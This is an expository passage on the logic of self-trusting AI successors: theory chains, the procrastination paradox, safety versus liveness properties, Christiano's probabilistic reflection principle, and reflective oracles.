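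At those links, T(n) proves that the theory fitting a certain description is Sigma-2-sound, but it can't prove that its successor's theory fits that description. A parent deciding whether to run a successor has the successor's source code, so the soundness proof helps only if the parent can match the description to the code.

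## A chain of true theories that can promise safety but not completion

At MIRI's workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found an endless chain of true theories that a designer can write down. They kept the kind of condition that Herreshoff had put on every link but weakened the trust, so that each theory asserts only that the next one is consistent. Agents using these theories can approve successors forever if their goal is to prevent something, but not if their goal is to get something done.

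### One consistency axiom for each theory

Let C(n) now be the sentence "n does not code a ZFC-proof of a contradiction", with ZFC in place of ZF. In Fallenstein's write-up, T(n) is PA plus a single axiom:

If C(n), then T(n+1) is consistent.

As in Herreshoff's chain, PA cannot prove that C(n) holds for every n, but if ZFC is consistent, it can prove each particular C(n). So T(n) proves outright that T(n+1) is consistent.

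Jacob Hilton's consistency proof for Herreshoff's chain also works here, with a weaker sequence of theories. If some number k were the first to code a contradiction in ZFC, T(k) would amount to PA, T(k−1) to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on back to T0. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T0 is consistent". As before, an actual contradiction in T0 would then let ZFC prove its own consistency, so if ZFC is consistent, T0 is too. The consistency of the later theories follows by induction. If T(n+1) were inconsistent, T(n) would prove both that T(n+1) is inconsistent and that T(n+1) is consistent, so T(n) would be inconsistent too.

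The axioms of PA are true, and the one other axiom of T(n) is true because T(n+1) is consistent, which was proved separately above. All the theorems of T(n) are therefore true, so T(n) is sound. This argument fails for Herreshoff's chain, where the extra axioms of T(n) are true only if T(n+1) is sound, which depends on whether T(n+2) is sound, and so on without end.

Agents in Herreshoff's chain are certain that ZF contains a contradiction. An agent that uses T0 in the new chain can't prove that ZFC is inconsistent, because that is false, but it can't prove that ZFC is consistent either. PA can verify the consistency proof above, so PA proves "if ZFC is consistent, then T0 is consistent". If T0 proved that ZFC is consistent, it would therefore also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

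Each theory in the chain is weaker than the one before it, since T(n) proves everything T(n+1) proves and also that T(n+1) is consistent. But Fallenstein points out that the proof-theoretic ordinal never rises along the chain and can't fall infinitely often, so from some point on it stays the same. Fallenstein also conjectured that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA. This is correct on the standard definition, because adding true sentences about numbers to PA does not raise its ordinal.

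### What a parent can infer from consistency

A consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Pi-1 sentence, because PA refutes all of those. T(n) can prove this, and it also proves that T(n+1) is consistent, so it proves the soundness schema for T(n+1) restricted to Pi-1 sentences. For some goals, this is all the parent needs. To approve a successor, the parent has to prove that an action is safe whenever T(n+1) proves it safe. "Action b is safe" means roughly "if the successor does b, the goal holds", which is a Pi-1 sentence if the goal is one and a computer can check whether the successor does b.

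Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world". It qualifies if, for each time t, a computation can check whether the world still exists at t. Such a check would be possible if the world runs like a computer program and only a limited amount of computation can happen before t.

The result also covers some goals that are a matter of degree. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the successor must prove that its action earns at least as much total reward as a fallback action. The reward in each time step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less, so that the total is finite. The claim is true if, for every pair of steps m and n, the action's rewards through step m, plus the maximum reward for every later step, are at least as great as the fallback's rewards through step n. If the rewards and their weights are computable fractions with a computable total weight,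 each of these comparisons is a finite calculation, so the claim is a Pi-1 sentence. "Better by at least 0.01" is also Pi-1. But "better by some amount" is Sigma-1, and the parent can't infer that it is true from the successor's having proved it.

A guarantee of this kind may be worth little by itself, since a successor that does nothing also doesn't destroy the world. Fallenstein and Soares borrow Ben Goertzel's description of the aim, an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The proofs cover only the second part. The designers rely on the component that suggests actions to make the AI beneficial, and they prove nothing about that component.

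### Why the parent can't trust a promise to finish

A consistent theory can still have false Sigma-1 theorems. T(n+1) has none because it is sound, but T(n) can't prove this. T(n) can't even prove that PA has no false Sigma-1 theorems. An agent that trusted PA about Sigma-1 sentences could combine PA's separate proofs for each hydra into the general theorem that a fixed strategy beats every hydra. T(n) doesn't prove that theorem. If it did, PA alone could prove that a search for either a win or a counterexample to T(n)'s extra axiom always ends. Since the axiom is true, there is no counterexample to find, and the search lasts as long as the game. Hydra games last too long for PA to prove that any such search always ends.

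If agent n in the button problem uses T(n) and, as usual, waits only if T(n) proves that a later agent presses, then every agent presses, including the first. The proof uses V, which is PA plus "ZFC is consistent". V is true, and it proves everything that any T(k) proves.

1. T(k) proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, somebody after agent k presses. In that case, the number of some later agent is the first to code a contradiction, and that agent has only plain PA to work with. It presses if PA is consistent, as the agents without self-trust do, and T(k) proves that PA is consistent.
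2. Suppose that agent k presses. Then T(k) does not prove that a later agent presses. Adding "ZFC is consistent" to T(k) would not change this, because together with step 1 it would give a proof for either case. So T(k) with this addition is consistent, and therefore V is consistent.
3. V can carry out steps 1 and 2 for all agents at once. If V proved that somebody after agent k presses, it would therefore prove its own consistency. Since V is consistent, it does not.
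4. T(k) proves nothing that V doesn't prove. So agent k has no proof that a later agent will press, and it presses.

The agents avoid the paradox because they can't leave the task to a successor. This would be a drawback if agent 0 couldn't reach the button and had to build a successor with a longer arm. Agent 0 could approve a successor whose program simply presses the button, since it can check what that program does. But it could not approve one that was free to work out for itself when and how to get the button pressed. (Pakhomov and Walsh's chain lets agents trust each other about Sigma-1 sentences, but the axioms of its theories are false.)

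### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists had already made this distinction between goals for practical reasons. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) called a statement that something will not happen in a program a *safety* property, and a statement that something must happen a *liveness* property. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that he started from Robert Floyd's 1967 method for single-process programs, which proved that a program gives the right answer if it stops, and separately that it stops. Few programs made of several interacting processes are supposed to stop, so Lamport generalised these two properties to safety and liveness.

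Alpern and Schneider gave the now-standard formal definition of liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions.

- A property is a *safety property* if every execution that violates it does so at some finite point, after which no continuation can put things right.
- A property is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning of an execution has some continuation that satisfies it.

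"Nobody ever presses the button" is a safety property, since a single press violates it permanently. "Somebody presses the button" is a liveness property, because even after a billion steps of waiting, a press in the next step would still satisfy it.

Many goals are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Somebody presses the button exactly once" requires a press, but a second press permanently violates it. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety property S contains every execution whose finite beginnings can each be extended to satisfy P. The liveness property L contains every execution that satisfies P or lies outside S. The executions in both S and L are exactly the executions that satisfy P.

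S is a safety property because any execution outside S has a finite beginning with no continuation that satisfies P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L. When P is "exactly one press", S is "never more than one press" and L is "at least one press".

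So every goal has a safety part, and the new chain can usually pass that part on. It can do so whenever a computer can recognise a violation, because "no violation ever occurs" is then a Pi-1 sentence. But the definition of safety requires only that a violation happen at a definite time. Suppose a machine must never print the code of a program that runs forever. This is a safety property, because any violation happens at the moment of printing. But no computation can confirm in general that a program runs forever. "Every program the machine prints eventually halts" is a Pi-2 sentence, and consistency alone doesn't justify a parent in accepting it from its successor. In the idealised button problem, where proof searches are unlimited, the safety property "nobody ever presses" is also Pi-2.

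Liveness properties match Sigma-1 sentences even less closely. "The machine makes progress infinitely often" is a liveness property, but it has the Pi-2 form "for every time, there is a later time at which the machine makes progress". Also, the definitions of safety and liveness concern all conceivable executions, while an agent reasons about one world. If that world is a program the agent can run, and the button gets pressed in step 40, the agent can prove "somebody presses" by running the program for 40 steps, without having to trust anybody's theory about it.

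### Two processes that copy each other

Engineers who verify large systems usually check one component at a time and assume that the others behave properly. When each component's proof relies on the others, the argument is circular. It is sometimes still valid, depending on whether the properties being proved are safety or liveness properties.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example with two variables, c and d, that both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d.

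The first claim is that both variables always equal 0. The first process keeps c at 0 if d is always 0, and the second keeps d at 0 if c is always 0. The conclusion that both stay at 0 is correct, because if either variable changed, one process would have to be the first to violate its guarantee, while the other was still meeting its own.

A second version of the example replaces "always equals 0" with "eventually equals 1". If d is eventually 1 and stays 1 long enough to be copied, c will eventually be 1, and vice versa. Each process again keeps its promise if the other does. But they copy zeros back and forth forever. Neither process is the first to break its promise, because there is no moment at which the promise is broken. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

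The agents in an endless chain of full trust make this mistake. Agent n promises that if agent n+1 keeps the corresponding promise, some agent from step n onwards will press the button. Every agent keeps this conditional promise, even though none of them ever presses the button.

Even for safety, the circular argument depends on timing. If two processes violated their guarantees at the same instant, each violation would excuse the other. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, therefore require each guarantee to hold one step longer than the assumption behind it. If the environment has behaved properly through time n, the component must behave properly through time n+1. *A Logical View of Composition* likewise describes the circular principle as unsound in general but sound for safety properties under some extra conditions. Its example is two processes that each keep an integer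 from decreasing as long as the other does.

The usual way to prove liveness is to find a quantity that can't decrease forever. *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024) describes the standard form of such a proof, in which a ranking never increases and keeps decreasing until the desired event happens. In the copying example, one could add a counter that starts at 10 and drops by one with each copy. A process that finds the counter at zero writes a 1 instead of copying. As long as the processes keep running, one of the variables becomes 1 after ten copies.

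Promises can be ranked too. *TaDA Live* (2019), a logic for proving that concurrent programs terminate, assigns each obligation to a layer. A process trying to meet one obligation may rely on other processes to meet another only if that one is in a lower layer. The layers can't descend forever, so processes can't depend on each other in a circle. The ladder of theories above ZFC has the same structure, so it must also run out.

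Two components can still depend on each other for liveness, provided that the dependence runs backwards in time. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* considers a processor that executes instructions out of order. An instruction finishes only if its inputs arrive, and its inputs arrive only if earlier instructions finish. The instruction that produces an input always enters the processor at least one time step before the one that uses it. A proof that inputs arrive for instructions entering at time t can therefore assume that instructions entering up to time t−1 finish. The argument goes back one step at a time and must stop at time 0. McMillan reduced the proof to five checks, which a 1990s desktop computer completed in about three seconds.

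In the button problem, the dependence runs forward in time, where there is no last step.

### Deadlines and counters

Adding a deadline turns the goal into a safety property. "Somebody presses the button by step 100" is one, because if step 100 ends without a press, nothing that happens later can satisfy it.

Suppose that agent n uses T(n) from Christiano and Fallenstein's chain and waits only if T(n) proves that somebody will press after step n and by step 100. No press can meet that condition for agent 100. T(100) proves this and is consistent, so it can't also prove that somebody will meet the condition, and agent 100 presses. T(99) proves that T(100) is consistent, so it proves that agent 100 presses. The theories before T(99) contain it, so every agent before agent 100 waits. The same happens when the line has a known last agent, but here the agents need to trust only one another's consistency.

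Verification tools use time in a similar way. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) adds explicit times to the guarantees between the parts of a network. The circular proof is valid because it is ordered by time, so engineers don't have to rank the parts themselves.

Making later success count for less can have the same effect as a deadline. Suppose a first press in step t is worth 1/2^t, so a press worth at least 1/8 has to happen by step 3. If the fallback policy is to press in step 3, each agent in Fallenstein and Soares's design can trust its successor to do at least as well as that policy, and therefore to get the button pressed by step 3.

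But setting a deadline requires knowing in advance how long the task may take. An agent searching for something may be able to prove that the thing exists without being able to prove any limit on how long the search will last. Letting each agent extend the deadline by one step doesn't help, because finishing "by some deadline or other" means the same as finishing "eventually".

A decreasing counter is more flexible. Suppose every agent that passes the task on must lower the counter, and an agent whose counter is at zero must press. If a computer can check what each agent does, "every agent obeys this rule" is a Pi-1 sentence, so T(n) can accept it from T(n+1). The parent takes only this safety claim on trust. It can prove by induction in PA that the counter can't go down forever, and therefore that somebody presses.

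The counter can start at an infinite ordinal instead of a finite number. If it starts five places above the first infinite ordinal, the agents can pass the task on five times, and the next agent to pass it on must set the counter to a finite number. By then the agents may know how big the job is. The delay always ends, but no one can name a latest date for it at the start. Unlike a ladder of theories, the counter limits only how often the agents put off the task, not how many successors they can approve, because the theories T(n) never run out.

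### A promise for an unspecified number of steps

Another of Fallenstein's designs lets every agent in the line use the same theory, with no condition about ZFC. It adds to PA a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for a natural number that the axioms don't specify. For each sentence φ, the theory has the axiom:

If this theory proves φ, and κ is greater than 0, then φ holds with κ−1 in place of κ.

The theory is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition "κ is greater than 0" fails, so all the new axioms hold trivially. Suppose the axioms are true when κ is 6. Then all the theorems are true when κ is 6. So if κ is 7, any theorem is true with κ−1 in place of κ, which is what the new axioms state. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ.

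Taking "0 = 1" for φ gives "if κ is greater than 0, this theory is consistent". This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the theory never proves that κ is greater than 0.

Suppose an agent at step t acts only after proving that the world stays safe through step t+κ. Its successor, at step t+1, will act only after proving in the same theory that the world stays safe through step t+1+κ. If κ is greater than 0, the parent can infer the successor's conclusion with κ−1 in place of κ, which gives safety through step t+κ. If κ is 0, the parent needs safety only through step t, which it can check itself. The parent has the proof it needs in both cases, so the chain of successors can continue forever.

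Each agent proves only that the world stays safe for κ steps, but the designers can conclude that it stays safe forever, because the theorem is true for every value of κ. The agents can't draw this conclusion inside the theory, where κ is a single unknown number.

The same reasoning works for a fixed deadline. Let the goal at step t be "if step 100 comes no later than step t+κ, somebody presses by step 100". Before step 100, an agent can leave this goal to its successor, as it can with keeping the world safe, but at step 100 it can't, because the goal then requires a press even if κ is 0.

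A parent can't leave an open-ended goal to its successor. Even if the successor proves that somebody will eventually press the button, the parent can infer only that somebody will press it if κ is greater than 0. The parent can't rely on anyone in the case where κ is 0, so it presses the button itself. Promising a press within κ steps doesn't help, because when κ is 0 that means pressing now.

The designers could allow agent 0 to act on a weaker theorem, such as "if κ is greater than 7, somebody presses". This is reasonable because the theory is also true when κ is 8, so the theorem guarantees that somebody actually presses. To prove it, agent 0 needs a successor that has proved the same thing with 6 in place of 7, because each inference about a successor uses up one unit of κ. That successor needs one that has proved it with 5, and so on. The number in the theorem is therefore another decreasing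 counter, and after a few more steps some agent has to press the button.

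## Christiano's probabilistic logic, which is certain that someone will press

All the agents described so far rely on proofs, and Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs. In 2013 Paul Christiano proposed replacing proof with probability. His system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about these probabilities. Christiano developed the idea with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász around the time of a MIRI workshop.

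MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. An older approach is to call liar sentences neither true nor false, but this also leaves many harmless self-referential claims undefined. Assigning such sentences a probability between 0 and 1 keeps more information about them.

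### Coherent assignments

The construction starts with a theory T, such as ZFC, and adds a symbol Prob to its language. Prob is meant to represent the system's own probabilities, but T has no axioms about their values. An *assignment* gives every sentence of the enlarged language a number from 0 to 1.

An assignment is *coherent* if it could come from drawing a model of T at random, where the probability of φ is the chance that φ holds in the model drawn. Theorems of T then have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and equivalent sentences have the same probability. For any ψ, the probability of φ is also the sum of the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ".

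Conversely, any assignment that obeys these rules is coherent. We can prove this by going through all the sentences in order and adding either the sentence or its negation to T at random, using its probability given the earlier choices. The resulting theory is complete and consistent, so it has a model, and the chance that it contains φ equals the probability assigned to φ.

### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

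Coherence alone doesn't connect the symbol Prob to the system's actual probabilities. A coherent system could give φ probability 1 and also be certain that Prob(φ) is 0. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) shows that the obvious remedy, requiring the system to be certain that Prob(φ) = x whenever it gives φ probability x, contradicts the laws of probability.

Campbell-Moore illustrates the problem with Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her if and only if her probability of being promoted is below 1/2. Suppose Alice knows this and knows her own probabilities exactly. If her probability is below 1/2, she knows that it is, so she is certain of the promotion and her probability is 1, which is a contradiction. If it is 1/2 or higher, she knows that too, so she is certain that she won't be promoted and her probability is 0, which is also a contradiction.

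Gödel's coding produces sentences that behave like Alice's promotion. For these sentences, the equivalence that causes the trouble is a theorem of arithmetic, so a coherent system has to give it probability 1. The system therefore can't avoid the problem by refusing to believe the equivalence, as some philosophers say a rational person in Alice's position should refuse to believe her boss's rule.

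Christiano's *probabilistic reflection principle* asks for slightly less than exact knowledge:

If the system's probability for φ lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then the system gives probability 1 to "Prob(φ) lies strictly between a and b".

The principle also applies when φ itself contains Prob.

Under this principle, Alice's probability must be exactly 1/2. If it were 0.4, she would be certain that it was between 0.3 and 0.45, and the contradiction would return. But every open interval around 1/2 contains numbers on both sides, so the principle doesn't force her to know whether her probability is below 1/2. She is certain that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and she gives probability 1/2 to its being a tiny bit below 1/2. (*Logical inductors*, which revise their probabilities day by day, have a similar approximate self-knowledge, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem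 of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).)

### Finding an assignment that describes itself

An assignment B *describes* an assignment A if, whenever A's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, B assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. A system satisfies the reflection principle if its assignment is coherent and describes itself.

A coherent assignment can easily describe another assignment. Given an assignment A, take a model of T in which Prob gives each sentence the probability that A gives it. Such a model exists because T leaves the values of Prob open. Let B give probability 1 to every sentence that holds in this model and 0 to the rest. B is coherent and describes A, but it usually doesn't describe itself.

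Some coherent assignment describes itself, by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns a compact, convex set in which each point has a set of partners. If every point's partners form a non-empty convex set, and partnership carries over to limits, then some point is its own partner. Here the points are the coherent assignments, and the partners of an assignment A are the coherent assignments that describe it. These partners form a convex set because if B and B′ both describe A, so does any weighted average of them.

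To check the condition on limits, suppose that A1, A2, A3, … approach A and that their partners B1, B2, B3, … approach B. If A's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, then so does An's for every n from some point on. The corresponding partners Bn assign probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies strictly between a and b, so B does too.

This step fails for exact knowledge. Suppose the probabilities for φ are 1/2 + 1/10, 1/2 + 1/100 and so on, and each partner is certain that Prob(φ) is above 1/2. In the limit, A's probability for φ is exactly 1/2, but B is still certain that Prob(φ) is above 1/2, which is false.

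Kakutani's theorem shows that a self-describing assignment exists, but not how to compute one. No ordinary program can compute a coherent assignment for a theory like ZFC, because such a program could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* defines a self-describing assignment that a machine with an oracle for the halting problem can compute.

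If the probabilities are defined explicitly, T might prove something about them that rules out the fixed point. To prevent this, the definition begins with a search for a T-proof that the assignment's outputs do not fit some finite pattern. If the search finds such a proof, the assignment produces exactly that pattern. T could then also prove that the pattern occurs, so if T is consistent, the search finds nothing. The drawback is that T can prove very little about the assignment.

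### The sentence G

Gödel's coding also gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "Prob(G) < 1". (This is a different sentence from the G in the proof of Gödel's theorem.) For any coherent system with the reflection principle:

1. Suppose that the system's probability for G is below 1. By reflection, the system is certain that Prob(G) is below 1. But that is what G states, so its probability for G is 1, a contradiction.
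2. So the system's probability for G is 1. Since G is equivalent to "Prob(G) < 1", the system is certain that Prob(G) is below 1.
3. The actual probability, 1, lies strictly between 0.9 and 2. By reflection, the system is certain that Prob(G) is above 0.9. In the same way, it is certain that Prob(G) is above 0.99, 0.999 and every other fraction short of 1.

The system assigns probability 1 to the statement that Prob(G) is less than 1. For every positive rational ε, it also assigns probability 1 to the statement that Prob(G) is greater than 1 − ε. This is a probabilistic form of omega-inconsistency. With probability 1, a model drawn at random has a value of 1 − Prob(G) that is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. The reciprocal of that value is larger than every ordinary number, so the model is nonstandard.

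One way to try to exclude such assignments is to require *N-additivity* as well as coherence, but no N-additive assignment can satisfy the reflection principle. Campbell-Moore calls an assignment N-additive if the probability that some number has a property is the limit of the probabilities that one of 0, 1, …, n has it. Under the reflection principle, the probability that some number has the property "Prob(G) is at least 1/(n+1) short of 1" is 1, but the limit is 0.

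Tying a probability to the ordinary numbers in this way also creates a difficulty that doesn't involve reflection. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) points out that such a probability can't be definable in arithmetic. It would give probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so its definition would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

G is false because the system actually assigns it probability 1. The situation amounts to a button problem with one agent, who presses unless it is certain that it will press. Since the agent is certain of this, it does not press the button.

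### Self-trust without Löb's theorem

This logic is attractive because it can express a kind of trust that no consistent theory can have in itself. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In Christiano's logic, for example, the system gives "0 = 1" probability 0, so by reflection it is certain that Prob(0 = 1) is below 1. It is therefore certain that if "0 = 1" has probability 1, then 0 = 1. If Löb's theorem applied, the system would have to be certain that 0 = 1.

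The same is true of every sentence φ. If the system's probability for φ is below 1, it is certain that Prob(φ) is below 1, so it is certain of "if Prob(φ) = 1, then φ". If its probability for φ is 1, it is certain of φ and therefore of the conditional. The system thus gives probability 1 to every instance of this conditional, which is a soundness schema for its own certainties.

Löb's theorem fails here because its proof needs a step from "T proves φ" to "T proves that T proves φ". The corresponding step for probabilities leads from certainty to certainty about one's certainty. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) adds this step as an axiom to a minimal theory of probability and derives a contradiction from a sentence like G:

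1. By the axiom, anyone certain of G would be certain of being certain of G.
2. That would make them certain that G is false, since G denies that anyone is certain of it. Being certain both of G and of its negation is incoherent, so nobody is certain of G.
3. That is what G states, so the theory has proved G and must give it probability 1.

Christiano's system avoids this contradiction because it is certain of G without being certain that Prob(G) is 1.

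Suppose that a parent and its successor both use this logic, and that the successor has a finite list of possible actions. For each action b on the list, the parent is certain that if the successor gives "b is safe" probability 1, then b is safe. Finitely many certainties add up to certainty about all of them, so the parent can approve the successor. The successor can approve another of the same design, and the line never has to end. (With infinitely many possible actions, this can fail, because the assignment is not N-additive.)

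But some of these certainties are false. The system is certain of "if Prob(G) = 1, then G", even though it assigns G probability 1 and G is false.

### The button

Fallenstein and Soares report that the logic suffers from the procrastination paradox "in almost the same form as proof-based systems". The result comes from a 2014 working paper by Fallenstein. In the following version, the same endless line of agents all share one coherent assignment that satisfies the reflection principle. Agent n waits if this assignment gives "somebody after agent n presses" probability 1, and presses otherwise.

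1. Suppose that the probability of "somebody after agent n presses" is below 1.
2. Anybody who comes after agent n+1 also comes after agent n. So the probability of "somebody after agent n+1 presses" is no higher, and it is also below 1.
3. By reflection, the system is certain that this second probability is below 1. By the agents' rule, it is then certain that agent n+1 presses.
4. So it is certain that somebody after agent n presses, which contradicts step 1.

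The probability is therefore 1 for every n. Each agent is certain that a later agent will press, so each one waits and no agent ever presses the button.

Letting the agents wait without being certain of a later press doesn't help. Suppose an agent waits if the probability of a later press is at least 99 percent. The same argument, with 99 percent in place of 1, shows that the probability is never below 99 percent, so every agent still waits. If the probability is strictly above 99 percent for every agent, the system is also certain, for each particular agent, that it waits. The system's confidence in a later press then depends entirely on nonstandard times, as it did in Herreshoff's chain.

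With the original rule, an agent can be wrong about the very next step. The fixed-point argument still works if we add to T the false axiom that Prob(φ) is below 1 for every φ. Any finite number of the open intervals describing an assignment leaves room to lower a probability of 1 slightly, so the new axiom is consistent with them. The resulting system assigns probability 1 to no agent being certain of a later press, and therefore to every agent pressing. Agent 0 is then sure that agent 1 will press, but agent 1 is just as sure about agent 2 and waits.

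### What the agents cannot believe about themselves

The proof that nobody presses uses the facts that the agents' assignment is coherent and that it satisfies the reflection principle. The designers know both facts. If the agents knew them too, they could follow the proof and discover that nobody was going to press.

Jessica Taylor, who also found a version of the button problem for agents that consult a *reflective oracle*, proved that the agents can't know this. Taylor distinguishes two forms of reflection. The *outer* principle is the one above, which relates the system's actual probabilities to its beliefs about Prob. The *inner* principle is a sentence in the system's own language, which states that Prob has the same property:

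For all φ, a and b, if Prob(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then Prob assigns probability 1 to the statement "Prob(φ) lies strictly between a and b".

Let R be the sentence "Prob is coherent and satisfies the inner principle". Taylor's theorem is that a coherent assignment that satisfies the outer principle must give R probability 0. The sentence G is enough to prove it:

1. Reason in T, and assume R. The argument that gave G probability 1 used only coherence and reflection, so it now shows that Prob(G) = 1.
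2. G is equivalent to "Prob(G) < 1", so G is false.
3. T therefore proves "if R, then not G", and the system is certain of this.
4. The system is also certain of G, so it gives R probability 0.

The button problem leads to the same conclusion. If R holds, nobody presses, by the argument in the previous section. But the system is certain that somebody presses, so it must be certain that R is false.

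According to Taylor, some weaker combinations are possible. A coherent assignment can satisfy the outer principle and be certain of its own coherence. Another can be certain of both its coherence and the inner principle, but it then violates the outer principle, so its beliefs about its own probabilities are sometimes wrong by a specifiable amount.

Christiano's system assigns probability 0 to R, although R is true of the system's actual probabilities. In one respect this is worse than what Gödel's theorem implies for a sound theory, which can neither prove nor refute its own consistency. Herreshoff's theories contain a similar error about ZF.

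Taylor hoped to build an assignment that gave its own reflection principle a positive probability, even a small one, and then to *condition* on the principle, which means recomputing every other probability on the assumption that the principle holds. Repeating this might have produced a system with more and more insight into itself. But conditioning on a sentence with probability 0 is undefined, and ordinary evidence never raises a probability from 0.

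A parent that uses this logic can still estimate its successor's probability for any particular sentence almost perfectly, and it can trust the successor's certainties about any particular action. The designers' explanation of why the successor's reasoning is good is that the successor is coherent and knows its own probabilities. The parent is certain that this explanation is false, so it will judge any plan that depends on the explanation to be worthless.

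One way to weaken the inner principle is to allow a margin of error. If Prob(φ) lies between a and b, the weaker version requires only that Prob assign a probability above 99 percent to "Prob(φ) lies between a − 0.01 and b + 0.01". The outer principle already makes the system certain of this for each particular φ, a and b. To reason about its equals in general, an agent needs a single statement that covers all sentences, but Christiano sketched an argument that this is still impossible when the margin is small enough.

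Another way is to require only that the system's beliefs about its own probabilities be right on average. For example, it could give G probability 2/3 while giving probability 2/3 to "Prob(G) = 1/2" and probability 1/3 to "Prob(G) = 1", because the weighted average of 1/2 and 1 is then 2/3. Some probability assignments satisfy a condition of this kind and also give probability 1 to the statement that they satisfy it. A commenter on *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* considered a related condition promising as a basis for self-trust. However, such a system may be badly wrong about its own probability for a particular sentence, as long as its possible overestimates and underestimates balance.

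## Agents that consult a reflective oracle

Christiano's probabilistic logic assigns probabilities to sentences. A *reflective oracle* does a similar job for programs. It is an imaginary device that any program can consult for answers about programs, including those that consult it. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proved that such a device is possible and used it to define agents that can reason about their equals. When these agents face the button problem, both pressing the button and waiting forever are consistent with the oracle's answers.

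### Random answers at the threshold

A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may flip coins and may call the oracle itself. If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers no.
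- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

The third rule avoids the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If its probability of outputting 1 were above 1/2, the answer would always be yes and the program would never output 1. If the probability were below 1/2, the program would always output 1. So the probability must be exactly 1/2, where the oracle may answer at random. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, credits this randomness with preventing paradoxes.

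The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as does the proof for Christiano's logic. No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a computer can approximate some of these oracles with guesses that converge, though at no known rate.

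Two agents that try to predict each other by running each other's code never finish, because each run contains a run of the other. With a reflective oracle, each can query the oracle instead. Suppose an agent has two actions, with utilities between 0 and 1. It writes a program that simulates both outcomes and outputs 1 with probability (u1 − u0 + 1)/2, where u1 and u0 are the simulated utilities of the first and second actions. Overall, the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when the first action has the higher expected utility. So the agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes the first action if the answer is yes. If the two actions have equal expected utility, the oracle's answer is arbitrary, and either choice is optimal.

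Agents that consult a reflective oracle can rely on a successor without a soundness schema. They ask the oracle what the successor's program will do, and the answer is correct if that program always halts.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that any finite group of such agents plays a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which nobody would gain by switching alone. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a finite game comes from some reflective oracle. If two drivers are equally happy to both keep left or both keep right, the choice of oracle determines which side they use.

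### The button as two programs

In Taylor's version of the button problem, agent i gets utility 1 if it or a later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Program A(i) outputs 1 if agent i presses, and program B(i) outputs 1 if agent i or a later agent does. If agent i presses, it gets utility 1. If it waits, its expected utility is the probability that B(i+1) outputs 1. So it must press if that probability is below 1, and may press or wait if the probability is exactly 1.

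Agent i can implement this rule by asking the oracle a single question, whether B(i+1) outputs 1 with probability *above* 1, and pressing if the answer is no. The oracle must answer no if the probability is below 1, but may give either answer if it is exactly 1.

B(i) uses the oracle because running A(i), A(i+1) and so on until one presses would never halt if none did, and the rules above cover only programs that halt. Let Q(i) be the program that outputs 1 if A(i) or B(i+1) does. To output 1 with the same probability as Q(i), B(i) queries the oracle on whether that probability is above 1/2, then flips a coin. On heads it outputs the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. On tails it queries again, with the threshold 3/4 after a yes or 1/4 after a no, and it keeps halving the range until the coin lands heads. This works because the oracle's answers are the binary digits of Q(i)'s probability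 of outputting 1. B(i) halts after two coin flips on average.

Every B(i) must output 1 with probability 1:

1. Suppose that for some i, B(i) outputs 1 with probability below 1.
2. B(i) is at least as likely to output 1 as B(i+1) is. So B(i+1) also has probability below 1.
3. Agent i must then press, so A(i) outputs 1.
4. So B(i) outputs 1 with probability 1, which contradicts step 1.

The proof does not determine the A(i). Since every B(i+1) has probability exactly 1, every agent's question falls on the threshold, and the oracle may answer each one either way. Agent 0 might press, or only agent 5,000, or all of them.

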